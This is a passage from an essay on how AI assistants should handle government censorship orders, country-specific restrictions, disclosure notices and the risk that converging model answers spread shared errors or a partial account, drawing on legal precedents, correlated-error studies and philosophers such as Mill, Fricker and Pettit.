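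OpenAI has financial reasons to please its partners. Albergotti notes that MGX, an investment vehicle backed by G42, bought shares in the company in October 2025. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, writes that regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a further round of $20 billion to $30 billion. These ties are not evidence that anyone exchanged content restrictions for money, but they are a good reason to publish the restrictions in any national version.

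### What the Oversight Board recommends

The Oversight Board wants companies to promise more than OpenAI has. It recommends a notice whenever a legal restriction, a company policy, a formal government request or informal pressure leads a model to refuse or change an answer. The notice should name the country and the restriction. The Board also wants companies to publish their policies on government demands that conflict with human rights law, explain how they respond to requests that affect any stage from training to release, and check whether their models have picked up restrictive norms by accident.

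These recommendations rest on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information. A state may restrict this freedom only by law, and only when necessary for aims such as national security or other people's reputations. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, wrote in 2011 that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with it. By that standard, the ban on Amina's death toll is illegitimate. The standard is less clear for many democracies' memory laws, because in 1996 the committee accepted France's conviction of a Holocaust denier.

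The treaty binds only the states that have joined it, and the UAE has not. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to companies everywhere, although they are not legally binding. Under Principle 23, when national law conflicts with human rights, companies should look for ways to "honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights". In Amina's case, this could mean reading the order as narrowly as possible, telling users about it and challenging it. Principle 19 extends a company's responsibility to harms linked to its business partners. The Board takes this to include clients who build products on a company's model, which OpenAI's consumer promises don't cover. On this reading, OpenAI would have some responsibility for a government version's answers, even if G42 ran it.

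Companies can ignore all of this because the Board issues binding recommendations only to Meta, as The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* notes. The Associated Press asked several AI companies to respond to the study and got no immediate replies, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. But at least one recommendation has worked elsewhere. In 2024, Meta followed the Board's advice to tell users when it had removed their posts because of a government request. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor argues that AI companies could start on transparency and better checks of their models right away.

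### Blocking by country

Search engines and social networks have dealt with conflicting laws for two decades, often by blocking content in one country and leaving it up elsewhere. Since 2012 Twitter, now X, has been able to replace a post with a message in one country while keeping the post visible in others.

The best-known legal fight over this began with the European right to have search engines remove certain links from results for a person's name. In 2015 CNIL, the French data protection authority, told Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine worldwide. Google removed them only from its European versions and used geo-blocking, which hides content based on the user's location, so that a person in France would not see the links even on the American site. CNIL found this insufficient and fined the company €100,000 (European Law Blog, *Google v CNIL Case C-507/17*,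 2019).

The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which largely sided with Google. Under the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019), a search engine must remove the links in all member states and discourage people there from finding them through its foreign versions, but EU law does not require it to remove them worldwide. The court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal in suitable cases. Canada's Supreme Court had already upheld such an order in 2017, which required Google to remove a company's websites from its search results.

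The ruling matters for assistants because any government could copy such a power. If France can decide what a Brazilian finds out about a French citizen, Amina's government can claim the right to decide what Clara reads about the shooting. Blocking an answer only in the country that forbids it at least keeps it available elsewhere. Amina can then still learn the figure from Boris, or from an assistant she reaches through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides her location.

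To get this benefit, an assistant has to apply the restriction by location rather than language. Boris asks in the same language as Amina, so a filter triggered by the square's name in that language would block the answer for him too. Geo-blocking also affects travellers. If Clara visits Amina's country for a week, she might get a shorter answer than she did the day before, and a notice would explain why.

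Public records of takedowns, such as the counts that Google and Meta publish, are another precedent. Lumen, a database at Harvard, collects copies of legal demands to remove online material. An AI company would have to adapt the format of these records, because an order about an assistant may concern a topic rather than a web page. A useful entry might give the authority that issued the order, the law, the topic ("casualty figures for the shooting"), the date, the countries affected and the number of answers that carried a notice. If the record listed no restrictions in Amina's country but local testers never saw the figure of 300, they would know to look for another cause, such as training data or an undisclosed request.

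### Fighting the order

A legal challenge can restore access to the full answer, but it may take years. Turkey blocked Wikipedia in April 2017 after the site refused to remove material linking the Turkish state to militants in Syria. The foundation that runs Wikipedia went to court, and in December 2019 Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled that the block violated freedom of expression. Readers in Turkey regained access to the uncensored encyclopaedia the next month, after more than two and a half years without it.

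Companies also lose legal challenges. Twitter sued the Indian government in 2022 over orders to block posts and accounts. In 2023 a court in Karnataka rejected the case and ordered the company to pay 5 million rupees, about $60,000. Governments may also threaten a company's local staff. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed an opposition voting app from their Russian stores after officials threatened to prosecute their employees in the country.

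An AI company should challenge orders to withhold a true answer where courts are independent enough to give it a chance of winning, and ask for permission to keep answering during the case. Where it has no realistic chance, a lawsuit may still force the government to put its demand in writing. This can help because an order to remove one casualty estimate restricts the assistant much less than a minister's vague complaint about its attitude.

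### When the law also bans the notice

Some governments want to keep their censorship secret. India's rules on blocking websites, for example, require strict confidentiality about requests and the action taken on them. The specification for error code 451 warns that some authorities might forbid sites to use it.

If Amina's assistant can't show a notice, refusing to discuss the shooting is better than giving her the official toll alone. Suppose she thinks the assistant would refuse 80% of the time if a banned count existed, and 40% of the time if none did, perhaps because the subject is violent. A refusal then raises her estimate of the chance that a banned count exists from 50% to 67%, while getting only the official toll from an assistant she trusts lowers it to 9%. The refusal doesn't falsely reassure her, though it also withholds everything else the assistant could have told her about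 the event.

Before any order arrives, the company can also warn new users in every country that some governments restrict answers and forbid disclosing the restriction, so any answer may be incomplete. Some internet companies use a related method called a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have received no secret orders. If the statement disappears, readers can infer that an order has arrived. This works once or twice, and a court may see it as evading the ban on disclosure. In countries where secret orders are routine, the statement would disappear early, and readers would learn nothing about later orders.

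A government can also restrict refusals. China's technical standard already limits how often a model may refuse ordinary questions. If a law bans both the notice and the refusal, the company can obey only by misleading people. To avoid that, it has to break the law or leave the country.

### Safety and risk to the user

Not knowing about an epidemic can kill someone, which is a more serious harm than a distorted view of the past. In July 2020, after Tanzania's government had stopped publishing its count of Covid-19 cases, new rules banned online content about outbreaks of deadly or contagious diseases without official approval. Under a law like this, an assistant might not be able to tell someone that a disease is spreading in her town.

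OpenAI has promised consumers easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but it doesn't explain in its localization statement what happens when the law forbids such information. Sometimes the assistant can give the advice without the banned claim. For example, it can explain how to make water safe to drink and when diarrhoea needs urgent treatment without confirming a cholera outbreak. This fails if people won't act unless they know the danger is real, and a person who isn't worried about cholera may not ask about water at all.

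When the law forbids an assistant from warning people about an outbreak, there is a strong argument for breaking it. The warning is most valuable in the first days, and a government may need longer than that to block the assistant. But a block would also take away the assistant's safety information on every other subject, possibly for years. The company should at least decide in advance which dangers justify that risk, because it won't have time to debate this during an outbreak.

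A true answer can also endanger the person who reads it. If Amina reaches the unrestricted assistant through a VPN, the figure of 300 will be in her chat history, and the assistant may store a note that she asked about the shooting. Police who search her phone could find both. A withholding notice also leaves a record that she asked about a restricted subject.

This is a reason to warn her and keep less data, not to withhold the answer for her own good. She knows more than the assistant about her situation and the risks she is willing to take. The assistant could explain that local law restricts the subject, offer a chat that leaves no history or memory, and then answer if she wants it to. The company must also be able to resist demands for the records it keeps. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for sending a government censorship order abroad,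 based partly on account information that Yahoo had provided.

### When leaving makes things worse

Google's time in China shows the appeal and the drawback of leaving. It opened a censored Chinese search site in 2006 and told users when it had removed results. In 2010 it ended its part in the censorship and sent users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. Much of its roughly one-third share of the Chinese search market then went to Baidu, a Chinese competitor that follows the censorship rules, and most Chinese users ended up with a censored search engine.

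A foreign company should probably keep its assistant available in a country that forbids some true answers, as long as the assistant can legally tell users when it is withholding something. Suppose the law affects 2 of every 100 factual questions that Amina asks. The assistant can answer the other 98 in full and mark the gaps in those two. If the company leaves, she may switch to a state-approved assistant that repeats the official account on those two. She would also get worse answers to some of the other 98 if that assistant is weaker in a subject such as medicine.

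Staying in the country is harder to justify if the government bans notices and refusals. The foreign assistant would then mislead Amina on the two restricted questions, as the state's product does, and perhaps more so because she trusts it more. The company's reputation would also make the official toll more believable. The company could justify staying only if its assistant's other answers were much better than any others she could get.

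If the company leaves the country, Amina may not have to rely on the state's assistant. Albergotti argues that governments will struggle to control open models, which people can download and run on their own devices, especially once the models are small enough for a phone. Dissidents could spread versions that answer banned questions. These models can work without a company's local office, servers or filters, though they may contain less information than the leading assistants and can't include new evidence unless someone updates them. Amina would also have to find a copy she could trust, because her government could release its own version that gives the toll as 40.

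## Could agreement spread one mistaken or partial account?

A company could give everyone the same wrong death toll by accident, and a government could do it on purpose. Identical answers let Amina, Boris and Clara argue from the same facts, but if an answer is wrong, all three get the same mistake.

The strongest case against convergence combines four claims. People have trouble noticing an error that all their sources share. Experts have sometimes agreed on something false until dissenters proved them wrong. A shared answer tends to favour the languages and institutions that produce the most text. And whoever sets the shared answer gains power over what people believe. If these claims are all true, people may be safer with assistants that disagree with each other.

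### Shared errors are harder to notice

Suppose Amina puts a yes-or-no question to five assistants, each of which is right 80% of the time, and goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%

If all five make the same mistakes, the other four add nothing to the first.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
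|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 94% | 80% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 99.9% | 80% |
| When one assistant is wrong, at least one other is right | 99.8% | 0% |

If the assistants made errors independently, Amina would almost always see some disagreement when one was wrong, but if they all made the same errors, she would never see any. Five matching answers could then make her more confident than she should be.

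The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority of independent voters, each more likely to be right than wrong, becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. But Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors who all saw the same evidence are not independent in the way the theorem requires. Their majority can be no more reliable than that evidence, however large the jury. The same limit applies to assistants that all rely on the same sources.

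Real models fall between the two columns. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. Some of that gap may exist because one wrong option is easier to mistake for the right answer, for people as well as models. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

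Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on judging how one sentence bears on another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Each correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so the task did not test factual knowledge.

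Models can also share errors when they estimate quantities. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different models were so closely related that 30 estimates would be worth about 1.65 independent ones. If assistants all underestimate a death toll, averaging more of their estimates will not correct the error.

Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong, while the correlations between pairs predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%. Comparing the models' answers to those 17 problems could not have revealed the correct ones.

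Agreement between models is still evidence that an answer is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. All 15 were right on 95 questions and all 15 were wrong on 5, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95% of the time. When the models disagreed, those that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

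The newest models may have fewer errors in common with other models. *HalluScore* (2026) found that the questions on which GPT-5 made things up often overlapped by less than 35% with those on which other models did. This is consistent with the results of Kim and colleagues, who looked only at questions that both models got wrong. A model that is rarely wrong can have little overlap with the others and still give the same wrong answers when it does fail.

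Choosing assistants that differ from one another could reduce shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together. When they chose groups of five models for their differences, the majority answer was wrong about 10% less often than in other, equally capable groups. This is a useful gain, but the models' errors were still far from independent.

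When an assistant makes the same error for every user, it is easier to find by checking answers against outside evidence. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong death toll only to the 5% of users whose profiles show that they admire the government. A historian who knows the burial records and asks once has a 5% chance of seeing the mistake. If the assistant gives everyone the wrong toll, she sees it the first time she asks, and one correction fixes it for everyone. This works only as long as some people still read the records themselves instead of asking an assistant what they contain.

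### How narrow are the answers?

Even an answer with no errors can spread a partial account. The best-known evidence that models resemble each other is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

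Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, because two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as highly similar. The original study's pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some similarity remains to be explained. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but don't claim to have disproved it. Neither study included human answers for comparison.

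None of these requests had a correct answer, so neither study measures factual error. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, come closer by counting claims about the world. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, split the responses into 70 million claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated:

diversity = e^(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …))

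Each p is the share of claims in one group. If a model makes four different claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If it makes one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, its diversity is about 1.2, although a user who asked enough times could still find all four.

By this measure, most families of models have become more diverse since 2022. But a sample of ordinary web pages from a Google search was at least 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, the best model in the study. Models were more diverse when they could search the web, and smaller models were more diverse than larger ones. The measure ignores whether claims are true, so a model could raise its score by inventing things. Still, people who replace web searches with an assistant probably see fewer of the claims that others have made about a topic.

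### Experts can be wrong together

An assistant that always reports the expert consensus will be wrong whenever the experts are. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people can never be sure an opinion they want to suppress is false, and wrote that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility". He added that even a false opinion is worth hearing, because people understand the truth better when they have to defend it.

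Mill argued that people can rely on their beliefs only if others remain free to attack them. He considered the objection that governments have to act on fallible judgements all the time, for example when they set taxes, so they should also be able to act on their judgement that an opinion is false and harmful. He replied that presuming an opinion is true because nobody has managed to refute it is very different from presuming it is true in order to prevent a refutation.

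A company that trains its assistant to give the consensus doesn't stop dissenters from publishing. But Mill also observed that facts and arguments have no effect on people who never encounter them. If most people learn about a subject from assistants, and every assistant leaves out a dissenter's view, few people will encounter it.

Stomach ulcers show the harm such an omission could do. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed ulcers on acid and stress, and treated them with drugs that reduced acid. Two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, suspected a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. In a study published in 1984, they found it in all 13 of their patients with ulcers of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. Many specialists were sceptical, and Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium to show it could inflame a healthy stomach.

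In 1988 Marshall and colleagues reported a trial in which duodenal ulcers came back within a year in 21% of patients who had cleared the infection and 84% of those who had not. A US National Institutes of Health expert panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients in 1994, and Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

An assistant in 1984 that said only "stress and acid cause ulcers" would have spread a mistake. A better answer would have been that most doctors blamed acid, that two researchers had found bacteria in every duodenal ulcer patient they examined, and that nobody yet knew whether the bacteria caused the ulcers or just lived there. The assistant could have added that a trial of antibiotics would help settle the question. That answer would have been correct for every user at the time.

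Reporting the evidence and the dissent therefore answers much of Mill's worry, but it has two limits. Most people who reject a strong consensus are wrong, so the assistant has to ask what new evidence a dissenter has before giving the challenge much space. Marshall and Warren had biopsies, but someone who says the shooting never happened may have no evidence. The assistant also can't report dissent that doesn't exist, and there may be none if young doctors accept its summary and stop examining biopsies for themselves.

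### Who gets left out of the common answer?

The figure of 300 comes from hospital and burial ground records. Suppose soldiers also shot people that night in a poor district on the edge of the capital, where families buried their dead without telling any official. Neighbours remember about 20 victims, but no newspaper has interviewed them. An assistant that tells everyone "about 300" leaves these victims out, and repeating the figure makes it look complete.

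The philosopher Miranda Fricker named two such wrongs in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. Fricker's example is Tom Robinson in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom the jury disbelieves because he is Black. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a group lacks shared concepts for its own experience because others have kept its members from helping to form them. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who suffered it struggled to explain what was wrong.

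Fricker doesn't count it as an injustice when a listener makes an innocent mistake about a speaker's reliability. An assistant may therefore give a checked burial record more weight than a rumour. But if it ignores the district only because reporters never thought its residents worth interviewing, its answer passes on the effects of the reporters' prejudice, even though the assistant has none of its own.

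Wright and colleagues found evidence of this kind of imbalance. They matched models' claims about people and events in eight countries to Wikipedia pages in English and in the local language. For five countries, the models drew on a significantly wider range of the claims in the English pages, and the reverse was true for none. Some tilt is unsurprising because the researchers wrote their requests in English, but the tilt means that Clara is likely to get the version of Amina's history that English-speaking editors wrote. Web search helped most for countries on which the search results were already varied (a correlation of 0.73), though the researchers ran all the searches from the United States.

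Models can do poorly on questions about local institutions, even in a major language. Of the ten written-answer questions that models answered worst in tests by Manrique and colleagues, four were about which article of a 2022 Colombian law governs some aspect of conciliation, a way of settling disputes out of court. The assistants' shared accuracy on American law does not help a Colombian who needs one of those articles.

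Giving different answers in different places would not solve this problem. If assistants mentioned the poor district's dead only to users there, only people who already knew about the deaths would read about them. A common answer that includes a neglected account can give it more readers than it has ever had. For example, the assistant could say that researchers have confirmed about 300 deaths, and that families in one district report about 20 more that nobody has yet investigated. To do so, it must search local sources. If no one has written down the families' account, someone has to interview them.

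### Power over the common answer

A person who controls the answer that a billion people read could change one sentence and alter what they believe about a war. Users caught an xAI employee's change to Grok only because they could read its system prompt, and most companies don't let users read theirs.

This objection applies even if every answer is accurate today. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people are unfree if someone can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. Similarly, people who rely on one company for their facts depend on its continued good behaviour.

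| Response | What it limits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| National models | Foreign control of local answers | Control by the government at home |
| Several competing assistants | One company's control of everyone's answers | Errors the assistants share, and laws that bind them all |
| Public oversight | Secret changes to answers | The overseer's own power |

A national model can serve a language that foreign companies neglect, and its makers can open it to inspection. Swiss public institutions released one called Apertus in 2025, with its weights and details of its training data, so researchers anywhere can study why it gives a particular answer. But a national model doesn't protect Amina if her own government is hiding the death toll. It could leave her worse off, because officials would no longer have to persuade a foreign company to cooperate.

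Competition makes it harder to suppress a fact through quiet pressure. Suppose an official privately asks every assistant company to drop the figure of 300, and each has a 50% chance of agreeing. With one company, the figure disappears half the time, but five companies that decide independently all agree only about 3% of the time. This protection is weaker when several apps run on the same model, and it fails when a law binds all five companies. Competitors can also win users by flattering them, and people with different politics may then choose assistants that give them different facts.

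A public overseer could require companies to publish their rules, record changes to system prompts and filters, and let outside auditors test the product, without ruling on which answers are accurate. A more ambitious overseer would make those rulings, but the dispute over the FTC's proposal shows why many people don't trust a government agency with that job.

Competition combined with modest oversight looks safest. When several companies offer assistants, one decision is unlikely to change everyone's answer, and disclosure helps people find out when a company has changed the answer its assistant gives. National models are a good addition where the press and courts are free enough to criticise them.

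### Should assistants agree on method instead?

Assistants could converge on how they reach an answer without aiming for the same conclusion. Each would say where a claim comes from, how confident it is and which informed people disagree, and would apply these rules to every user. Amina might read:

"About 300 people died, according to researchers who compiled hospital and burial records. I'm confident the toll was far above the government's figure of 40, but less sure of the exact number. Families in one district report about 20 more deaths that nobody has investigated."

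Two companies that follow this method with the same evidence will usually reach similar conclusions. Their agreement is some evidence for those conclusions, because neither copied the other. If an assistant changed its answers to match its competitors', users would see more agreement but learn less from it. When assistants disagree, their stated sources help a user find out why. For example, one may have counted only deaths in the square, while the other included people who died later in hospital.

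Wikipedia has worked this way for two decades. Under its rules, editors should cite reliable published sources and cover significant views in proportion to their support in those sources, but the rules don't dictate conclusions. Anyone can read the history of each page. But people have to enforce these rules. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation published a report on the Croatian edition, where a small group of administrators had held control for about a decade and used it to promote nationalist distortions of history, including about Croatia's fascist state in the Second World War. The edition had broadly the same rules as the others, but too few independent editors to enforce them. Croatian editors regained control with help from the wider Wikipedia community.

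Citing sources helps only if they support the claim. When Manrique and colleagues checked 5,140 legal citations in the models' written answers, 53.2% were correct, and nearly all the rest pointed to a real rule that didn't support the claim. GPT-5.4 did best, with 90.3% correct, but it was also the grader. The models answered from memory, and an assistant that opens the document should do better. Many users never follow a link, though, so the assistant or an auditor still has to check that each source says what the answer claims.

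A model can give the same wrong answer many times, so repetition is an unreliable way for developers to measure confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed a test in which GPT-4.1, an older model, answered hard science questions 50 times each. It gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Companies should instead base a model's stated confidence on its record on similar questions, so that claims given 90% confidence are true about 90% of the time.

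A shared method also gives power to whoever writes it. A rule to trust only official statistics could lead every assistant to answer 40, and so could China's standard of "mainstream perception". The rules on sources therefore need as much public criticism as the answers do.

Agreement on method works best when people have time to read and the evidence is incomplete or in dispute, as with the causes of a war, a new medical finding or a contested death toll. It works less well when someone has to act quickly. A man who has taken too many painkillers should be told to get emergency help now, even if he feels well, rather than given a survey of expert opinion on the toxic dose.

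An assistant can give everyone the same recommendation even when the facts are uncertain. Suppose a county's website gives 5 October as the last day to register to vote, while the state's website gives 6 October. The assistant can tell everyone in that county to register by the 5th, because someone who registers too late could lose their vote, and registering a day early is little trouble. It can then mention that the two websites disagree.

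People also need short answers when they want to act together. Amina and Dana can't easily coordinate around three paragraphs on burial records, but both can remember "about 300". An assistant can give that figure first, then the sources, its confidence in the figure and any known disputes. Users in a hurry can stop at the figure, while the rest shows anyone who doubts it where to start checking.
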